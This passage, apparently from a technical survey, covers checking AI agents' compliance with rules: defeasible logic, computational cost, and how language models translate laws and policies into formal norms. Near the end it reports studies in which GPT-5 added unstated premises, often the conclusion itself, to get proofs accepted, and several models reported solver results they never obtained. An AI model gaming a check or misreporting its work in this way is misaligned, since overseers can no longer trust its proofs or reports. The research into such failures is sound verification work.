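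Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their test for means works badly when the two effects involve the same object, as happens in some ordinary cases. For example, if a medicine cures a patient but makes them drowsy, removing the patient removes the cure, so drowsiness would count as a means to the cure and the doctrine would forbid the medicine.

Two of the conditions are also hard to certify. The program treats an action as not forbidden if it can't prove a prohibition, and treats harm as unintended if it can't prove the intention. But a prover's failure to find a proof doesn't in general show that none exists. The usual evidence that a prohibition can't be proved is a model in which it is false, but their logic defines its operators by proofs rather than possible worlds, so such a model isn't readily available. One new fact can also change the verdict, as it did with the pharmacy's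 certificate.

### What checking costs

Maher explains why defeasible reasoning takes only time proportional to the size of the rule book if the rules contain no variables. The program deletes each proven condition from the rules that contain it, and deletes a rule when one of its conditions is unprovable. A rule with no conditions left gives a reason for its conclusion. This is fast because each condition is deleted at most once. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) also finds linear time for a logic designed for large rule sets, but exponential time for arbitrary theories.

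So for one action and a rule book of this kind, the checker hardly needs the agent's derivation, because it can repeat the reasoning in about the time it takes to read the rules. It can't work out on its own which facts are true, so the certificate's factual claims deserve most of the scrutiny.

Checking every run of a process is much harder. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest (2021), in *Proving Regulatory Compliance*, study business processes without loops, in which each task makes certain facts true or false. Full compliance means that every possible run obeys the rules, and partial compliance means that at least one does. The cost depends mainly on whether duties may mention only single facts, such as "the record is encrypted", or also formulas, such as "the record is encrypted or contains no name":

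| What must be shown | Duties about single facts | Duties about formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Every run complies | Polynomial time | co-NP-complete, even for one duty that always applies |
| At least one run complies | Polynomial for one duty that always applies, NP-complete for several | NP-complete |

The case of one conditional duty about single facts was still open for partial compliance. *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (2020) shows that the polynomial result for full compliance extends to sets of conditional duties. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Pierre Kelsen had already proved that full compliance with a single conditional duty is co-NP-complete if the duty may contain formulas.

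The proof for one unconditional duty uses von Wright's truth tables in a new way. For any formula with n propositions, we can build a process with n steps, each of which makes one proposition either true or false. The process has 2ⁿ runs, one for each row of the truth table. If the only duty is to keep the formula true throughout, every run complies exactly when the formula is true in every row. A fast method for checking compliance would therefore also be a fast method for recognising logical truths, and no such method is known.

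A breach is easy to prove because one non-compliant run is enough. Regorous, a compliance checker described in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014), reports the runs, tasks, rules and obligations behind each breach. In a trial with a new telecommunications code, it found breaches that company analysts had missed. It checked five of the trial's six processes in seconds and the largest in about 40 seconds, so checking realistic processes can be far easier than in the worst case.

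Real agents can also run programs that loop with no fixed end. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves that no procedure can confirm every program that obeys "never open the safe" without also approving one that breaks it. A procedure can confirm any violation by running the program until it opens the safe. For "every customer eventually gets an answer", no procedure can confirm all the compliant programs, and none can confirm all the violating ones. If the rule covers only the first T steps, compliance with either rule can be decided in about T steps.

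A sound checker must therefore reject some safe programs. This matters less when the agent can write a different program or, as in Ciliberto and colleagues' system, choose another action it can prove safe.

### Facts that no proof supplies

In the data-protection example, Peter's nationality, his ownership of the data and the unlawful processing are all assertions. "Unlawful" is a legal conclusion that none of the permitted grounds for processing applied, but LogiKEy receives it as a fact.

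Suppose the pharmacy's delivery log contains postcodes and medicines but no names. It may still be personal information if someone could use it to identify a customer in a small village. If a program labels the log "not personal", the ban on disclosing personal information doesn't apply, and the agent can send the log to an advertiser and still produce a valid proof of compliance.

A missing label can have the same effect as a wrong one. If the rule is "personal ⇒ ¬send", an agent that never checks whether the log is personal gets the same verdict as one that has established that it is not. Denying by default would block the agent from sending the log until someone showed that it was not personal, but would not catch a false label.

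Facts about intention are harder to obtain. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two self-driving cars with the same values and the same available actions. One has learned to like killing dogs. Each car has to hit either a person or a dog, and each hits the dog. Under the doctrine of double effect, only the car that didn't want to kill the dog has complied. A checker can't tell the cars apart by their conduct, and if it asks them what they intended, it has to trust their answers. It can't calculate their intentions from their values either, because an agent may value something highly, such as winning a million dollars, without intending to bring it about.

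Ciliberto and colleagues avoid this problem by checking only what an action does, not why the agent chose it. They still need judgments that no formula provides, such as whether a hotel is suitable for a family. Before the work starts, both parties appoint an "expert", which can be a particular language model with a fixed prompt, and agree to accept its verdict as true. The system records each rating, so the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better one.

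The proof then shows only that the hotel's recorded rating is at least 7. The hotel could still be bad, because the expert rates hotels from photos and reviews, and fake reviews could mislead it. Similarly, the proof that the agent stayed within the budget relies on a model of what the booking tool can charge. Ciliberto and colleagues ask the parties to record each remaining assumption and name who will answer for it, so that a family with a bad hotel knows whom to ask about the rating.

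## Translating written rules into formal norms

The €2,000 limit in the family's contract is easy to write as a formula. Most written rules are harder to translate, and a checker can't detect a bad translation because it compares conduct with the formula, not the written rule.

People have translated laws into logic by hand since the 1950s. As Vernie and Grabmair recount in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), Layman Allen used a truth table in 1957 to show that a formal version of part of the US tax code was equivalent to the original. In 1986, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published the British Nationality Act as a program in Prolog, a language whose rules have the form "this holds if these conditions hold".

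Translating written rules into formal norms by hand is slow. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) note in *Law and Order* that the US government's Direct File system for tax returns cost $16 million and took more than two years to build. A language model can now draft a translation much faster, so checking whether the draft is correct is the harder task.

### One clause, two translations

Suppose the pharmacy's policy contains this clause: "Do not send customer records to other companies, except couriers and insurers that the customer has approved." A translator has to make five decisions to write it as a formal norm.

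The translator first chooses the predicates, which are the facts the formula can mention. "Send" might or might not cover letting an insurer view a record on the pharmacy's website. "Approved" has to specify which company the customer approved, or approving one insurer would open the record to all of them.

Next comes scope. The words "that the customer has approved" may describe both couriers and insurers, or only insurers. English grammar allows either.

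The translator also has to write the exception as a permission and not as a duty, as with the U-turns.

The exception must then take priority over the ban. The word "except" implies this, but leaves unclear whether the exception also overrides other bans in the policy, such as one on sending records abroad.

Finally, the translator has to decide how the program should treat missing log entries. If the log contains no approval, the program can treat the customer as not having approved, which blocks the agent. If the policy were instead worded "unless the customer has objected", treating a missing objection the same way would let the agent send the record. The safe assumption therefore depends on how the clause is worded.

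In the notation of defeasible deontic logic, both translations contain the ban and the rule for insurers:

- r₁: company ⇒O ¬send
- r₂: insurer, approved ⇒P send

They differ in the rule for couriers, which is "courier ⇒P send" if approval matters only for insurers, and "courier, approved ⇒P send" if it matters for both. In each translation the permissions outrank r₁. The two give these verdicts:

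| Recipient | Has the customer approved it? | Approval needed for insurers only | Approval needed for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | Yes | Permitted | Permitted |
| Courier | No | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Insurer | Yes | Permitted | Permitted |
| Insurer | No | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Any other company | Either | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Both translations are defensible. The first fits what customers expect, since someone who orders a delivery expects a courier to be involved and rarely cares which one. The second fits the clause's apparent purpose of giving customers control over their records. If the agent gives a record to an unapproved courier, it can prove that it complied under the first translation, while an auditor can prove a breach under the second.

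### How well language models translate

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 6,232 tasks about US federal tax, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. Each task supplies the text of the rules, the facts of a case and a question. The model either answers directly or writes a Prolog program that encodes the rules and facts, and a solver then runs the program.

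OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the 35 hardest tax calculations, at 44.4%. Writing a program instead of answering directly raised accuracy in some areas and lowered it in others. When o3 had worked examples, its programs got 90.8% of the hard baggage fees right, compared with 37.8% when it answered directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 41.2% of the hard tax calculations right by answering directly, but only about 22% by writing programs.

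Many failures were programs that gave a wrong answer without an error message to warn the user. Dou and colleagues examined the cases that three OpenAI models got wrong on every attempt. In housing law, more than nine in ten of these failures came from applying the wrong rule. In the tax calculations, the most common cause was a mistake about the facts, such as a taxpayer's filing status.

The benchmark's reference programs carry a similar risk, because a program that contains the wrong rule can still answer a yes-or-no question correctly. Language models wrote the programs, and Dou and colleagues kept each one that ran and gave the right answer, checking only a sample by hand.

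In a June 2026 follow-up (*DAR*), Dou, Jurayj and colleagues put the statute in a file that the model could search, instead of pasting all of it into the prompt. GPT-5.2's score on the hard tax calculations rose from 30% to 60%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 36% to 54%. Weaker open models did worse than before; Qwen3.5-35B's score, for example, fell from 34% to 11%. These results may understate what GPT-5.2 can do, since the researchers had set its reasoning effort to "none". The search tools helped the stronger models answer questions, but the researchers didn't ask the models to write a formal version of the statute, which a checker would need in order to judge later cases.

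Newer models translate much better, at least when the source is easier. In October 2026, Han and colleagues reported on tax forms and their official instructions. Their system turns each computed line of a form into a small function, and the whole program runs to more than 10,000 lines. It then runs the program on sample tax returns. If a line comes out wrong, a model rewrites that function. The final test uses returns that accountants prepared and that the system has not seen. These are the shares of 2025 returns that three models got entirely right:

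| Model | Computes the return directly, with web search | Translates the forms once | Translates, then repairs the whole program | Translates, then repairs line by line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |

GPT-6 was much more reliable at translating the rules than at doing the calculations itself. For the two Claude models, most of the benefit came from running the program and repairing it. However, on the 2024 forms, GPT-6's first translation got every return right, and repairing the whole program lowered the score to 86.3%.

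These results don't carry over directly to statutes. Whoever wrote the tax forms had already decided what the law requires and put it in steps that ordinary taxpayers can follow. Han and colleagues chose forms partly for this reason. A translator working from the tax code itself would have to make those decisions too.

### Models that reason without a prover

Some systems skip the translation and let a language model apply the written rules, so the model has to draw the deontic inferences that a prover would otherwise draw. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando et al., 2025) tests this ability with 11 one-step patterns, including Ross's paradox and free choice, and eight kinds of syllogism.

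Even the best models were often inconsistent on basic inferences. If "it is obligatory to answer" implies "it is permitted to answer", then "it is not permitted to answer" must imply "it is not obligatory to answer", but models often accepted one of these inferences and rejected the other. Negation caused particular trouble in the syllogisms, which is a problem for rule books full of "not", "unless" and "except".

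Like people, the models also reasoned worse when the content clashed with common sense. One of the test sentences was "It is not obligatory to care for your children". A company's rules may clash with common sense just as much, and a model still has to apply them as written.

The word "must" also needs care because it can express a duty, as in "she must submit the form", or certainty, as in "she must be an expert". A translator that turned every "must" into O would produce duties that nobody had imposed. Ozeki and colleagues found that whether models reasoned better about duties or certainty depended on the task, whereas psychologists commonly assume that people find duties easier.

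### Comparing translations by their decisions

We found the disagreement about couriers by listing cases, without knowing which translation was right. Vernie and Grabmair automate this search:

1. Nine language models each translate a provision of EU law into a tree of conditions, joined by "and", "or" and their negations.
2. One of the nine, Claude Opus 4.6, matches conditions in different trees that express the same concept.
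3. For each pair of trees, a solver finds the smallest combinations of facts that lead to different verdicts. For the pharmacy's clause it would find one, in which the recipient is a courier and the customer has not approved it.
4. A model turns selected combinations into short stories that a lawyer can judge.

They applied this to ten provisions. Of the 304 pairs of trees with enough in common to compare, only about half always gave the same verdict. Trees that shared more of their conditions were, if anything, slightly more likely to disagree. For a reviewer, similarity between two translations is therefore weak evidence that they decide cases the same way.

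One disagreement concerned Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans certain systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race. An exception in the article mentions both lawfully acquired datasets and law enforcement, and it has the same kind of ambiguity as the pharmacy's clause. In the test case, a company sells police forces a system that infers race from faces. Four models' translations banned the system because they required the data to be lawfully acquired, and four others allowed it because they treated law enforcement as an exception by itself. The European Commission, in its guidelines, also reads the exception differently from civil-society groups.

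Another disagreement came from a plain mistake. An EU directive protects consumers from unfair contract terms that they had no chance to negotiate. A term counts as non-negotiated if the company drafted it in advance, or if the company claims that the parties negotiated it but can't prove this. Kimi K2.5's translation required both conditions, so it failed to protect a gym member when the gym's manager made up a clause on the spot limiting the gym's liability for injuries to €500.

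The method can't find errors that translations share. For example, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 both made advance drafting part of the definition of a non-negotiated term, although the directive gives it only as one case of such a term. Vernie and Grabmair gave the models only the text of each provision, without the definitions and guidelines that a lawyer would consult, so some disagreements might disappear with more context.

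If a trusted translation already exists, a prover can compare a new one with it on every possible input. Han and colleagues did this for 50 randomly chosen lines of the tax program that Claude Opus 5.5 had written. They proved that 43 matched the trusted version and found inputs on which the other seven differed. Six differences were errors by the model. The seventh was an error in the trusted version, which gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

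Such proofs cover cases that tests miss. The accountants' returns exercised nearly every line of the tax program but only about 73% of its branches, the alternative paths a calculation can take. A program can therefore get every test return right and still contain errors in the rest of its branches.

### Translating there and back

Usually there is no trusted formula to check a translation against. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) check translations without one. A model turns a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model diagnoses which of the three steps went wrong and repairs it.

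The experiment used 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the state's Parks and Wildlife Code. Before any repairs, between 45% and 67% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the legal code. In the best arrangement, GPT-5.2 translated the rules and Claude Opus 4.6 located the errors, and 91% of the traffic rules and 95% of the wildlife rules passed.

A higher pass rate doesn't necessarily mean better translations. When Claude did all the work on the traffic rules, it located about three quarters of the errors in the second or third step. Repairing those steps doesn't change the original formula, so many of these repairs only removed false alarms.

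A small human check supports this. One of the researchers judged 25 formulas without knowing the solver's verdict, and found that 13 of the 14 that had passed and 8 of the 11 that had failed were faithful to the rule. The other three that had failed had only a detail wrong. The round trip seems better at identifying formulas that are safe to accept than at identifying bad ones. Results from a separate model that judges whether two sentences imply each other were less reassuring. Across all the runs, it flagged a serious change of meaning in about 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed.

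The rules that were hard to repair often contained exceptions, mixtures of "and" and "or", or limits that vary with another factor, such as a speed limit that depends on vehicle type. For others, the fixed vocabulary lacked a necessary word, so the model used different substitutes in the first and third steps.

Amrollahi and colleagues warn that the test can't detect an omission in the first step, because the English that comes back has the same omission. It can't detect ambiguity either. Under one translation, the pharmacy's clause comes back as "The agent may send records to any courier, and to insurers that the customer has approved." That sentence is clear, so the next step reproduces the same formula and the translation passes, as the rival translation would.

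### What human reviewers found

Automated checks also missed errors about who may do what. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had one model write scenarios, rules and facts based on the EU's data protection law. Four other models scored the results for realism, form, logic and legal accuracy. Of the 400 samples that scored high enough, people reviewed 120 that seemed to involve little ambiguity. Most of the errors they found were in rules that ran correctly and were consistent.

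In one scenario, a manufacturer hires a medical company to check whether its machine operators are fit for work. The law lets the medical company process the operators' health data. The translation applied this permission to the whole programme, so it also allowed the manufacturer's personnel department to store their anxiety scores. The logic was fine, but its predicates didn't distinguish who was processing the data or why. The translator of the pharmacy's clause would make a similar mistake by leaving out which company the customer had approved.

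Another translation concerned people's right to receive their own data in machine-readable form. It made "identity verified" a condition for having this right, although checking identity is only a step in handling the request. Because the system treats anything missing from the list of facts as not established, a company that never checked anyone's identity would owe nobody their data.

One error about facts involved an online pharmacy customer who had left the box for marketing emails unticked. The model still listed as a fact that processing her data was "necessary for legitimate interests", one of the grounds the law accepts, and the four scoring models accepted this.

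The successful translations mostly concerned rights and duties with a fixed list of conditions. Nguyen and colleagues found that models did worse with absolute rights, narrow exceptions and violations that consist of failing to act. If nobody told a customer about a leak, for instance, a program that reasons only from logged events may have no fact to apply the rule to, so the translator has to represent the omission itself as a fact.

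### Valid proofs from invented premises

A model that both translates a rule and proves something from it can also go wrong by changing the premises until the proof works. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) looked for this in 303 general logic problems, none specifically about norms. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated English premises into Lean and tried to prove or refute a conclusion.

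Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating when a model did everything in one pass. The models usually reported failure when they couldn't find a proof, even when the instructions included a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

The results changed when the researchers fixed the translation first and asked for the proof separately. In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5 added premises that were not in the translation. More than half of these stated the conclusion as a premise. Lean accepts such a proof because the conclusion follows from the premises. Comparing the proof's premises with the original translation reveals the additions, which is another reason for a certificate to identify the exact rules it uses.

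DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed the fixed premises, but it sometimes mistranslated them to begin with. In one problem from the one-pass test, it translated "a design by Max" in the conclusion as a design that Max adores. This interpretation appeared in its written reasoning, but the language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge missed it. Comparing premises can't reveal such an error, because the premises never change.

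Models can also misreport a solver's result. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on translating contract clauses and using a solver to decide whether one statement follows from another. All five sometimes reported a solver result without running the solver, and the result they reported differed from the one the solver actually gave. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, although nearly half of Qwen's cases involved code that didn't work. A checker should therefore run the solver itself and ignore the model's account of the result.

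### What only an authority can settle

When two translations disagree, someone has to find out why. The directive on unfair terms makes either condition sufficient, so Kimi K2.5's version is wrong, and a careful reader can correct it. By contrast, careful readers have studied the exception in the AI Act and still disagree about it. Only a court or the legislature can settle that dispute. A better translator couldn't, and asking more models would only show which reading is more popular. The pharmacy wrote its own clause, so it can simply rewrite it.

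Vague words are harder to notice than ambiguous grammar. Suppose the pharmacy gives a parcel and the customer's details to a self-employed cyclist. The ban applies only to companies, and it is unclear whether the cyclist counts as one. Both translations of the clause use the predicate "company", so a solver that compares them finds no disagreement about the word. The question arises only when someone has to decide whether the predicate is true of the cyclist. Lawyers call this open texture, meaning that a word's application to new cases is not fixed in advance.

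Having several people label the same cases can reveal vagueness. Wang and colleagues asked whether statements follow strictly from contract clauses, and their two annotators agreed on 81% of the examples. Most disagreements were about whether a clause was explicit enough to support the statement. For example, one contract covered all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Most readers would assume that speech counts as a "form", and so that the clause covers information conveyed in conversation, but the contract doesn't state this. Under the strict standard, 89 examples that the original dataset had labelled as clearly supported or clearly contradicted became undecided.

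The same problem affects how we read the benchmark scores. In DeonticBench's immigration tasks, the right answer is whatever the appeals office decided after weighing several factors. A model that predicts a different decision may have mistranslated the law, or it may have weighed the factors in a way another official would have accepted. The score doesn't distinguish between the two. This is less of a problem for the tax calculations, because the tax rules usually determine one amount.

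Wang and colleagues propose using the solver to narrow down what a lawyer has to decide. When a conclusion doesn't follow from the text, the solver looks for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would make it follow or rule it out. In the contract example, the lawyer might only have to decide whether speech is a form of disclosure, rather than spell out everything that lawyers take for granted. The proposal still needs testing, and it relies on a model to generate sensible assumptions.

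Until somebody decides, the pharmacy can run both translations and let the agent send a record only if both permit it. This protects customers who care which courier has their details. But if only an unapproved courier is available tonight, a customer may go without medicine because of a reading the pharmacy never intended.

Once the pharmacy or a court has chosen a reading, the specification should record the choice separately from the text, along with who made it and when. Each certificate should identify the reading it relies on. If a court later rejects that reading, the pharmacy can find the records its agent sent because of it.
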